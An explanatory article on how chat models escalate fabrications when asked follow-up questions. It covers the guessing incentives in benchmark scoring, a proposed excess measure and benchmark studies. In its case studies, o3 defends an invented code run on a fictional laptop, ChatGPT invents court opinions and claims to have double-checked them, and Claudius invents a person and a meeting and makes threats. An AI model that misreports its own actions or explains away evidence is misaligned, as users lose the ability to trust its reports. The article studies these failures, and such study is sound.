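# Escalating fabrication in AI models under follow-up questions, compared with clinical confabulation

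## How a chat model answers and why it sometimes makes things up

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers written questions in ordinary prose. Chat models sometimes state something specific and false as fluently as they state anything else. Most researchers call this hallucination, though they disagree about what the word covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The narrower term "fabrication" means a specific claim, stated as fact, that nothing in the model's training data, its tools or the conversation supports.

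Suppose a user asks a chat model whether a nap helps people learn vocabulary. The model replies that it does and cites a 2016 study by Halvorsen and Reid in which nappers recalled 23% more words than people who stayed awake. The study doesn't exist, but the user has no reason to suspect this and asks how many people took part. The model might answer "64 undergraduates", reply that it cannot confirm the study and should not have cited it, or replace the study with another, real or not. Which of these does it do, and why?

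Doctors see a similar pattern in patients who confabulate, meaning that they produce false statements or memories without intending to deceive. Confabulation typically follows brain damage, and some patients do it only when questioned. Several researchers have borrowed the word for models. How far the comparison holds depends partly on how the models work.

### One word at a time

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers use human ratings and automatic scores to adjust the network further until it follows instructions and behaves like an assistant.

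The basic operation is the same after both stages. The network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. (The units are really "tokens", which can be whole words or fragments, but little here turns on the difference.) In the notation of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the probability of a whole text is a product of such steps:

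p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the words before it.

A network completing the words "The study had a sample of" has to assign probabilities to possible continuations even if its training data did not include the study. It might give 4% to "64", 3% to "120", 3% to "48" and the rest to thousands of other continuations. These numbers are plausible because studies of this kind have samples of about that size. The network could also continue with "I cannot find that study", and how likely it is to do so depends on its training. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026), a guide for life scientists, draws the same contrast between predicting what would plausibly come next and looking up a verified fact.

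The spread shows up when somebody repeats a question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The network turns input text into output probabilities by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record these activations and train a simple classifier to check, for example, whether true and false answers produce different patterns. They can also alter the activations partway through and see how the output changes. Earlier work that Kalai and colleagues cite found that activations carry some information about whether an answer is accurate. A model can therefore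 state a falsehood confidently even when its activations contain some sign that the answer is unreliable.

### What the model reads before each reply

A conversation does not change the network's adjustable numbers. A chat has continuity because the model processes the earlier messages again before each reply, including its own, with markers that show who wrote each one. Companies store some of the intermediate calculations to save time, and they may shorten very long conversations, but each reply is still based on that text.

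So when the user asks for the sample size, the input includes the sentence about Halvorsen and Reid, with no label showing where it came from or how doubtful it was. By the formula above, each word of the new answer depends on that sentence, and a number is a plausible continuation of a conversation that already contains a study. Measuring how strongly a model's earlier answers influence its later ones requires experiments.

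Many recent models also write out hidden reasoning before the visible answer, as OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini describes. Some systems drop this reasoning between turns, so that only the visible reply enters the history. Others keep some or all of it, and practice has shifted over time. Suppose the hidden reasoning behind the first answer included a remark such as "not sure of the exact citation, this one sounds right". If the system drops that reasoning, the next turn's history contains the citation without the doubt. A user who then asks the model why it named that study will get a reconstruction, because the model no longer has access to the original reasoning.

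Because the history is only text, an experimenter can write part of it in the model's place. Text inserted this way is called a prefill. It can be a complete earlier answer or the first few words of a reply, which the model then has to continue. With a prefill, a researcher could give the Halvorsen and Reid citation to twenty different models, including some that would never have produced it, and ask them all for the sample size. The comparison would be fair because every model would start from the same fabrication. It would also be somewhat less realistic, because a model may respond differently to a sentence it would have been very unlikely to write than to one of its own.

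### Why models guess

A model that lacks an answer could abstain by saying that it does not know or cannot tell. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, have given the best-known account of why models so often guess instead, first in the 2025 preprint and then in a revised version in *Nature*. Their account covers both pretraining and how developers score the finished model.

The pretraining half starts from a sorting task. Mix true statements and random errors in equal parts, and use the network to sort them by counting a statement as valid if the network gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a pretrained model generates errors is at least roughly double the rate at which it missorts:

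error rate ≥ 2 × (missorting rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays that never appeared in the training data, the network can do little better than guess, so it missorts close to half of them. Doubling that gives a bound on the error rate that can approach 100%. The |V|/|E| term barely lowers the bound, since every correct date has 364 wrong ones. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, so the network sorts it almost perfectly and the bound falls to nearly zero.

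A rule of thumb follows for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

The theory explains the invented study less well than it explains a wrong birthday. Authors publicise their papers, so most real references appear many times in the training data, and the rule would predict few errors. Yet Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references have been a prominent source of hallucination. They suggest that the network may store titles less reliably than a database does. That is a reasonable guess, but it differs from the theorem's explanation.

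The theorem also doesn't make fabrication inevitable in a finished product. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites it alongside a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that anyone could build a model that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible because Xu and colleagues count every mismatch with the truth as a hallucination, including an abstention.

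The way models are scored may explain why developers have not trained the guessing away. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average at 1 in 365, the odds of a blind guess at a birthday in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025).

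A penalty for errors reverses this. If a wrong answer loses L points, the 10% guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 × L on average, which is below zero when L exceeds 1/9. In general, a guess raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Expected score of a 10% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 |
| 1/9 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 |
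| 3 | 75% | −2.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave a little, but under its marking guide an abstention could still rank below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

Two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect on rankings. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on 63.2% of the questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with about −5 points per hundred questions compared with −56 for o4-mini.

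More telling, to my mind's eye of the evidence, is what happened when the

 researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model's knowledge was the same in both runs, so most of those extra errors came from a change in its willingness to guess.

The opposite instruction works less well. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how much credit they would earn for abstaining, at levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points per error. The models mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained every time. The researchers also tried having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers conflicted.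 On ordinary SimpleQA questions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

These results show that the incentive exists, but they do not trace any particular model's fabrications to a leaderboard, and OpenAI itself grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Post-training can also lead to the same behaviour. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound confident.

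### How often current models fabricate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis regularly publishes results from it. Unusually, the test's "hallucination rate" excludes questions that a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part.

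In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones). Its results imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and under 5% wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. When it did not give the right answer, it therefore gave a wrong one roughly two times in three. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

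The questions are hard by design, so everyday rates are probably lower. Also, not every wrong answer is strictly a fabrication. Kim and colleagues found that models answer some questions correctly after simple rewording, which means the fact was already available to the model.

Questions about things that don't exist are closer to the Halvorsen and Reid example. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names, asking them to sort the names into knowledge groups or answer "NA" if a species was unknown. In 33.6% of 11,399 runs, the model assigned a group to a nonexistent species. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, while the full GPT-5 correctly treated 97.5% of the names as unknown. The false names in this test came from the user, whereas the one in the conversation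 about naps comes from the model's own previous answer.

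## What counts as escalating fabrication, and three recorded cases

Escalating fabrication is answering a follow-up question with new unsupported claims that build on an earlier fabrication. The model in the nap conversation does this if it answers "64 undergraduates", because that answer is a second invented claim that depends on the first.

A simple way to test whether a new claim builds on an earlier one is to ask whether it could be true if the earlier one were false. The claim that sixty-four undergraduates took part in the study builds on the citation, because they cannot have taken part in a study that nobody ran. "Most sleep researchers recruit students" could be true whether or not Halvorsen and Reid exist, so it doesn't build on the citation, even if the model has no support for it. The claim also has to be new. A model that repeats the 23% figure hasn't escalated the fabrication,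 though it hasn't corrected it either.

### Five replies and four kinds of follow-up

A model that has cited the study can respond to a follow-up in five main ways.

| Reply | Example | Escalating fabrication? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding detail | "The sample was 64 undergraduates." | Yes |
| Repeating | "Yes, Halvorsen and Reid published it in 2016." | No |
| Explaining away | "You can't find it because the journal took its archive offline." | Yes |
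| Switching to a different fabrication | "Sorry, I meant Larsen's 2014 study", which doesn't exist either | No |
| Retracting | "I can't confirm that study and shouldn't have cited it." | No |

Real replies often mix categories. A model might apologise, withdraw the sample size and supply a journal name in the same paragraph, so it is safer to classify each claim than each reply. A model can also abstain on the detail ("I don't have the sample size") without withdrawing the study. This counts as repeating, because the user still believes the study exists. Switching is easy to mistake for honesty because it usually opens with an apology and withdraws something, but it still leaves the user with a false reference.

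What the user asks matters too, because each kind of follow-up adds something different to the history:

- A request for detail ("How many people took part?") takes the study for granted.
- A request for a source ("Where did you find this?") asks what the claim rests on, without suggesting that it is false.
- Expressed doubt ("Are you sure?") suggests that something may be wrong but carries no information about what.
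- Contrary evidence ("I searched two databases and there is no such paper") gives the model a fact that conflicts with its earlier answer.

A model can't explain evidence away unless some is present, so a researcher who only asks for details will never see it do this. That researcher may also see few retractions, because the questions don't prompt the model to retract anything. Two studies of the same model could therefore report quite different behaviour just because the researchers asked different questions.

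### Two similar errors that fall outside the definition

Sometimes a false claim grows within a single answer. The model might give the citation, the sample size, the name of the university and a quotation from the abstract all at once. The later details still depend on the earlier ones, but no follow-up question prompted them.

In the other case, the user supplies the falsehood. If the user opens with "Tell me about Halvorsen and Reid's nap study" and the model describes the study, the model has accepted a false premise, as many models did with the made-up species names. This may be sycophancy, or the model may simply be continuing from the text it was given. Either way, the error did not come from the model's own earlier answer. A prefilled fabrication is harder to classify because it fits the definition by appearing in the model's turn, but the model did not generate it.

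### A measure

Counting the new claims is not enough, because models also invent details about things that exist. Ask about the sample size of a real nap study and the answer may still be wrong. A fairer measure subtracts those ordinary errors:

excess = F − T

F is the average number of new unsupported claims, per follow-up turn, that build on a fabricated first answer. T is the same average, for the same follow-up, when the first answer was true.

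In an invented example, a researcher collects 100 conversations in which a model cited a nonexistent study and 100 in which it cited a real one. The researcher replies to each with "Tell me more about how they ran it." The model's answers about nonexistent studies contain 200 new unsupported claims that build on the citation, so F is 2.0. Its answers about real studies contain 50, so T is 0.5, and the excess is 1.5 claims per turn.

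The next table compares this terse model with a wordier one, and then with itself after an instruction to write twice as much.

| Invented example | New claims of any kind per reply | F | T | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse model | 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wordy model | 15 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Terse model, answers twice as long | 10 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The terse model does worse than the wordy one on the excess, even though the wordy model's raw count, F, is twice as high. The wordy model invents nearly as much about real studies, so most of its fabrication has little to do with the first answer having been false.

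Subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of length. Doubling the length of the terse model's answers doubles its excess, from 1.5 to 3.0, even though the shares of unsupported claims stay at 40% after a fabrication and 10% after a true answer. So it makes sense to report those shares alongside the excess, or to hold answer length fixed. Researchers also have to decide beforehand what counts as one claim, since "Sixty-four undergraduates at Leeds" could be one or two.

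A positive excess also doesn't show that a model is fabricating to support its earlier claims. A model that supplied a number whenever anyone asked for one, regardless of its earlier claims, would still score above zero. It would sometimes give the correct sample size for a real study, but any sample size it gave for an invented study would be wrong. The measure captures how much extra fabrication a follow-up draws, but a different comparison is needed to find out why.

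### The pre-release o3 and its laptop

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release in April 2025. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report that the model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests, and defended the claim when users questioned it.

In their best-known example, a user asked o3 for a prime number. o3 supplied one and claimed to have used code to produce it. The program run is a more important fabrication than the number, because a model could produce a wrong number through bad arithmetic alone. When the user asked about the process, o3 added more details about the run.

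The user then pointed out that the number was not prime. This is unusually good contrary evidence because anyone can check it. o3 admitted that the number was wrong but still claimed the run had happened, and blamed a "clipboard glitch" for the mismatch. This is a clear case of explaining away, since a glitch could only have corrupted the output if there had been output to copy. The example also shows why classifying whole replies would be misleading, because this reply contains both a correct retraction and an invented claim that protects the larger fabrication.

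o3 also claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the results into its answer. A language model has no laptop. The make and year add nothing to the answer except a reason to believe it, and they could not be true unless the run had taken place.

Transluce counted 71 transcripts in which o3 claimed to have used a laptop. That is enough to rule out a single freak reply. It is not a rate, because Transluce was probing for this behaviour and many of the conversations pressed the model about exactly this subject. Nor did every conversation end in a standoff. In many of them o3 finally admitted that it could not run code. A researcher who looked only at the last reply would record a retraction, while one who stopped two turns earlier would record an escalation, which is a good reason to count per turn. (Transluce suggested that part of the cause may be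 that o3 loses its hidden reasoning between turns.)

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents under which the airline's bankruptcy would have paused the deadline, but his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases. So he used ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of search engine. The judge later fined the lawyers. His decision, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), quotes several of the prompts and examines each case that ChatGPT invented.

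Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy paused the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, and ChatGPT listed three cases with citations, summaries and long, favourable quotations, according to the brief his own lawyers filed (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), in *Memorandum of Law*). When he wrote "Show me more cases", it gave him more. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

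Most of this is not yet escalating fabrication. The opening answer was a legal argument that Schwartz had requested, so the invented cases were the first fabrications. Each invented case was separate and did not depend on the others. The prompts were also leading, since they asked only for cases on one side of the question.

Escalation began when Schwartz asked to see the cases themselves. When he asked for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" and produced what it called a brief excerpt from the opinion. In a declaration quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Schwartz recalled that such excerpts came with a case caption, legal analysis and internal citations, all of which presuppose that a court decided the case.

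Avianca's lawyers could not find most of the decisions, and in April 2023 the court ordered Mata's side to produce copies. Schwartz printed two real decisions from his firm's database. Maulsby and colleagues acknowledge that he went back to ChatGPT for the other six, and the firm filed the text ChatGPT generated.

The *Varghese* opinion names three real judges, one of whom sits on a different appeals court. Its docket number and its page in the official reports belong to other cases. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent. ChatGPT produced the sort of material that court opinions contain, but much of it conflicted with text a few lines earlier, which shows that such additions don't have to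 be consistent with each other.

The invented *Varghese* opinion also cites six decisions that don't exist, at least not as cited. All six appeared within one answer, so on their own they show an error spreading through a text. But ChatGPT then supplied text for one of them, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. The chat history that Maulsby and colleagues describe includes a "brief excerpt" from it. (There is a real Supreme Court case called *Zicherman*, from 1996, about something else.)

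Some of the opinion's other citations are to real cases, but those cases don't contain the quotations attributed to them or don't support the points they are cited for. T is meant to capture this kind of error. The invented quotations show that ChatGPT could fabricate material even when the case was real.

Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, in an exchange that Willison (2023) transcribed from screenshots in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. ChatGPT said it was, which repeated the fabrication in reply to expressed doubt. When Schwartz asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the confusion, claimed to have double-checked, and said the case could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. That reply added at least two new claims, the check and the listings. Willison points out that ChatGPT had no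 means of checking anything, and suggests that "yes, I double-checked" is just a common answer to "are you sure?" in its training text. Schwartz then asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT said they were in the same databases.

It is disputed when Schwartz questioned ChatGPT. In his affidavit of 25 May, he strongly suggested that he had checked before filing the papers. In his declaration of 6 June, he said he had asked after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer. Castel treated the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm. The date hardly affects how ChatGPT's replies are classified, but it matters more for how representative they are. If the June declaration is right, Schwartz no longer trusted ChatGPT when he questioned it. Maulsby and colleagues write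 that he wanted to show how far ChatGPT would go to mislead him.

On 27 May 2023, Willison also tried to reproduce the invented opinion, and found it surprisingly difficult to get one without obvious warnings in the reply. One prompt, which asked for a complete summary of *Varghese* by name, sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes an apology that ChatGPT could find nothing about the case. Willison's prompt supplied the false case, so by the definition above these trials test whether ChatGPT accepts a user's falsehood. OpenAI may also have changed the model since Schwartz used it. Still, the same prompt produced opposite replies, so any single transcript is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves.

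### Project Vend

The last case began without a lawyer or tester trying to get anything out of the model. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It had a tool for keeping notes because the full history was too long to process at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes what happened over two days.

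On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. A real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, which was strong contrary evidence because the employee was in a position to know. Claudius then threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The threat does not add to the count because it is not a factual claim, but Claudius did not withdraw its claim about Sarah either. Of the five replies, repeating is the closest match.

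During the same exchanges, Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. This made the Sarah story bigger in the everyday sense, but it wasn't escalation by the strict test, because the visit could have taken place whether or not Sarah existed. If Claudius offered the visit as proof of its dealings with Andon Labs, it was part of a defence, but this is hard to judge because Anthropic summarises the exchange and quotes only fragments.

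The claimed visit does start its own chain, because visiting in person requires a body. The next morning, Claudius told customers it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

On 1 April, Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic security that never happened. According to the notes, someone at the meeting explained that, as an April Fool's joke, Claudius had been modified to believe it was a person. Claudius repeated this explanation to employees and stopped claiming to be a person.

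Claudius's meeting looks like explaining away, but it differs from o3's clipboard glitch. o3 used the glitch to maintain its earlier fabrication, whereas Claudius dropped its earlier fabrication and invented the meeting to excuse having made it. I would class this as a retraction plus a new fabrication. The meeting does not depend on Claudius being a person, so it adds nothing to the excess, even though the model was still inventing events. Anyone who uses the measure should therefore count all new fabrications as well as those that build on the first.

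The setup makes it harder to decide which claims had support. The instructions described Claudius as a digital agent, so its claims to a body contradicted them. But they also stated that people at Andon Labs would restock the machine, so Claudius was right to expect a human contact there, though it invented Sarah. It had also been told that it was using email when it was actually using Slack. Anthropic acknowledges that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive, and says that it does not understand what triggered the episode or how the model recovered.

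### Why these cases give no rates or causes

One well-documented instance is enough to establish that a behaviour occurs. The o3 transcripts show explaining away, and the court record shows a model adding detail on request, at surprising length. The cases also show that a model can keep a fabrication through several turns and then drop it, with or without honestly explaining why.

None of the three records has a usable denominator. *Mata* became public because the lawyers filed ChatGPT's output in court. If ChatGPT had apologized to another lawyer instead of supplying an opinion, no court would have recorded it. Anthropic selected two unusual days from about a month of shopkeeping. Transluce has many more conversations, but it searched specifically for failures. None of the records includes the matched conversations that T requires, with a true first answer and the same follow-up.

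The models are also old. Schwartz used ChatGPT in early 2023, and Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3. Anthropic and Andon Labs adjusted Project Vend for a second phase, so the later shop does not exactly repeat the first.

ChatGPT's answer that *Varghese* was a real case has three possible explanations. The earlier messages mentioned *Varghese* repeatedly, which may have made "yes" the most likely continuation. ChatGPT might also have said yes to the same question in an empty conversation, because the name looks like a real case and it had no way to look it up. Finally, Schwartz's earlier prompts had made it obvious what he hoped to hear, which may have influenced the answer. All three explanations predict the same reply, so telling them apart requires asking the same question many times while changing one thing, such as whether the invented case appears in the conversation history.

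## Experiments on whether models invent more when asked for more

Experiments can supply the denominators that court files and a shop's chat logs lack. Between November 2025 and July 2026, researchers published five studies in which they sent follow-up messages to chat models on a large scale and scored the replies. In these messages, they asked for more detail, slipped in a falsehood, or invited the model to talk about itself. Requests for detail give a model the clearest opportunity to build on its own earlier fabrications. None of the studies calculated the excess, F − T, so their usefulness here depends on what each one compared.

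### Requests for details and sources

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents the test that most resembles ordinary use. The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a witness may testify that the defendant spoke, the night before an assault, of going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The tested model answers, and then a second language model reads the exchange and writes a natural follow-up question. Each conversation has two follow-ups and therefore three answers. Outside coding, every question carries an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim, so each follow-up calls for both detail and a source.

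An automatic judge samples five claims from each answer, searches the web and reads the cited source, including the full PDF when available. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist as cited or does not support the claim. In coding, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three citation areas and all 200 in coding.

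| Hallucination rate (%) | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 84 | 86 | 32 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with web search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |

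The averages need careful interpretation because they combine three percentages of claims with one percentage of whole answers. Web search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine, and the model's rate in coding rose slightly.

The rates are also high because the standard is strict. Under the judge's instructions for legal cases, a citation fails if a single detail, such as the year, is wrong, and a description fails if the source supports it only in part. The instructions for research and medicine are similar. So a failed claim is often a milder error than an invented study. On research questions without web search, 84.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed, but only 38.6% had a faulty reference. In the other 45% or so, the reference was correct but the source did not support the claim. These are ordinary errors of the kind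 T measures.

The whole result depends on the judge's accuracy. Two postgraduates each spent about ten hours checking ten research answers, which contained just over 120 claims. The judge agreed with them on 97% of references but on only 87.9% of content decisions, compared with 92.5% agreement between the two postgraduates on content. This agreement is respectable for such fiddly work, but ten answers from one area is a small sample.

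The hallucination rate rose as conversations went on in the three citation areas. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a rise with each additional turn in every model tested. The rate fell in coding.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes in the conversation history influence its later answers. As evidence, they note that some incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later.

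| Model (research questions) | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

In total, 137 of 1,860 incorrect references (about 7%) reappeared, which is weak support for the explanation. This count would miss cases where a model builds on an incorrect reference without citing it again. But repeating a reference isn't escalation, and Fan and colleagues don't report how often correct references reappeared. If correct references reappeared at the same rate, the table shows only that models sometimes stay on topic.

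A simpler possible explanation for at least part of the rise is that the later questions are harder, whatever the model said first. The instructions for generating legal follow-ups specify a question that is "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". An opening question about the rules of evidence might have a textbook answer, while a follow-up about precedents for one exception to those rules may not.

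Fan and colleagues' explanation of the coding result supports the same conclusion. They say coding conversations start broad ("build X") and then narrow to tasks like fixing one function, which leaves less room for inventive mistakes. This seems right. The coding result is also some evidence against the idea that earlier errors are the main cause, because the models could read their earlier errors in those conversations too, yet their error rates fell.

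The way code is scored may add to the drop. If every function call has a 2% chance of being invented, independently of the others, then an answer with 20 calls has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one invented call, while an answer with five calls has about a 10% chance. Shorter answers would therefore score much better even if the model invented calls at the same rate.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions. Some concerned invented items, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar". Others concerned real but obscure ones, such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery or the DOI of a paper with six citations. For artworks and papers, the question templates were identical for both kinds. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest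 that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but too few to make it correct.

Tests with names invented by the experimenter don't show that models are safe once a conversation contains a fabrication, because they may underestimate how readily a model elaborates on its own inventions. The model may never have been likely to produce the name of an experimenter's made-up mountain, while a study it invented itself, with a likely pair of surnames and a likely year, may look much more like an obscure real paper. HalluHard doesn't test this possibility directly.

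The newest models in HalluHard date from December 2025. In the Artificial Analysis results, some later models fabricated much less on single questions, so HalluHard's absolute rates are probably out of date for the leading models. Single-question results don't show whether the rise over turns has also shrunk.

### Messages that contain a falsehood

In the next three studies, the user introduces the falsehood, so whatever the model adds is not escalating fabrication in the strict sense. The studies still show how much a model will add to a false premise.

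*What About the Scene With the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a conversation about *Good Will Hunting*. A user asked ChatGPT about the scene with the Hitler reference, and ChatGPT described one, although the film has no such scene. The researchers turned this into a test called HAUNT, using 1,000 highly rated films and the 1,000 most downloaded novels on Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted the paper for 2026, according to an article one of the researchers wrote for The Conversation, which Stuff republished.

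HAUNT has three steps:

1. The model writes two true and two false statements about each film or novel.
2. In a separate conversation, the model sees the four statements without labels and marks each one true, false or "I don't know".
3. In another conversation, a user names the two false statements as favourite scenes.

The second step tests whether the models can recognise their own falsehoods, and mostly they can. Excluding "I don't know" answers, the five models correctly judged between 91.7% (DeepSeek) and 98.9% (GPT-5) of their own statements about films. Their behaviour in the third step varied far more. The table also includes the original Hitler question. Dutta and colleagues asked the models this question about the same films, then insisted in a second message on "an explicit reference to Hitler".

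| Model | Accepted its own false film scenes | Confirmed a Hitler scene after one message | Confirmed it after either message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Very few | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4 | 11.2% | 34.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 13.3% | 46.1% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.7% | 50.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 64.6% | 58.5% | 77.3% |

The results for novels were similar, with Gemini and DeepSeek again the most vulnerable and Claude even more resistant than it was on films.

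Gemini and DeepSeek were also the models that elaborated on invented scenes. When a user praised an invented scene in which Red, a prisoner in *The Shawshank Redemption*, tries to escape in a laundry truck, DeepSeek called it "gut-wrenching" and explained why it was so moving. Gemini congratulated a user on choosing an invented moment from *3 Idiots* and described its effect on the character. GPT-5, Grok and Claude more often corrected the user. But the pattern depends on the question. When asked about Hitler, Grok 4 invented a line of Hindi dialogue for the film *Rockstar* about his failure as a painter. Hitler was rejected from art school, but nobody mentions him in *Rockstar*. GPT-4.1 invented lines for *Fight Club* and *Memento*.

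GPT-5 accepted 13.3% of its own false scenes but confirmed a Hitler reference in 46.1% of films when first asked. About 11.6% of the films do mention him by name. One likely reason for the difference is that the false scenes tend to contradict the plot. For example, the police can't recapture Andy Dufresne if he escapes from Shawshank for good. A passing remark about Hitler wouldn't contradict the plot, so ruling it out would take a near-complete memory of the script.

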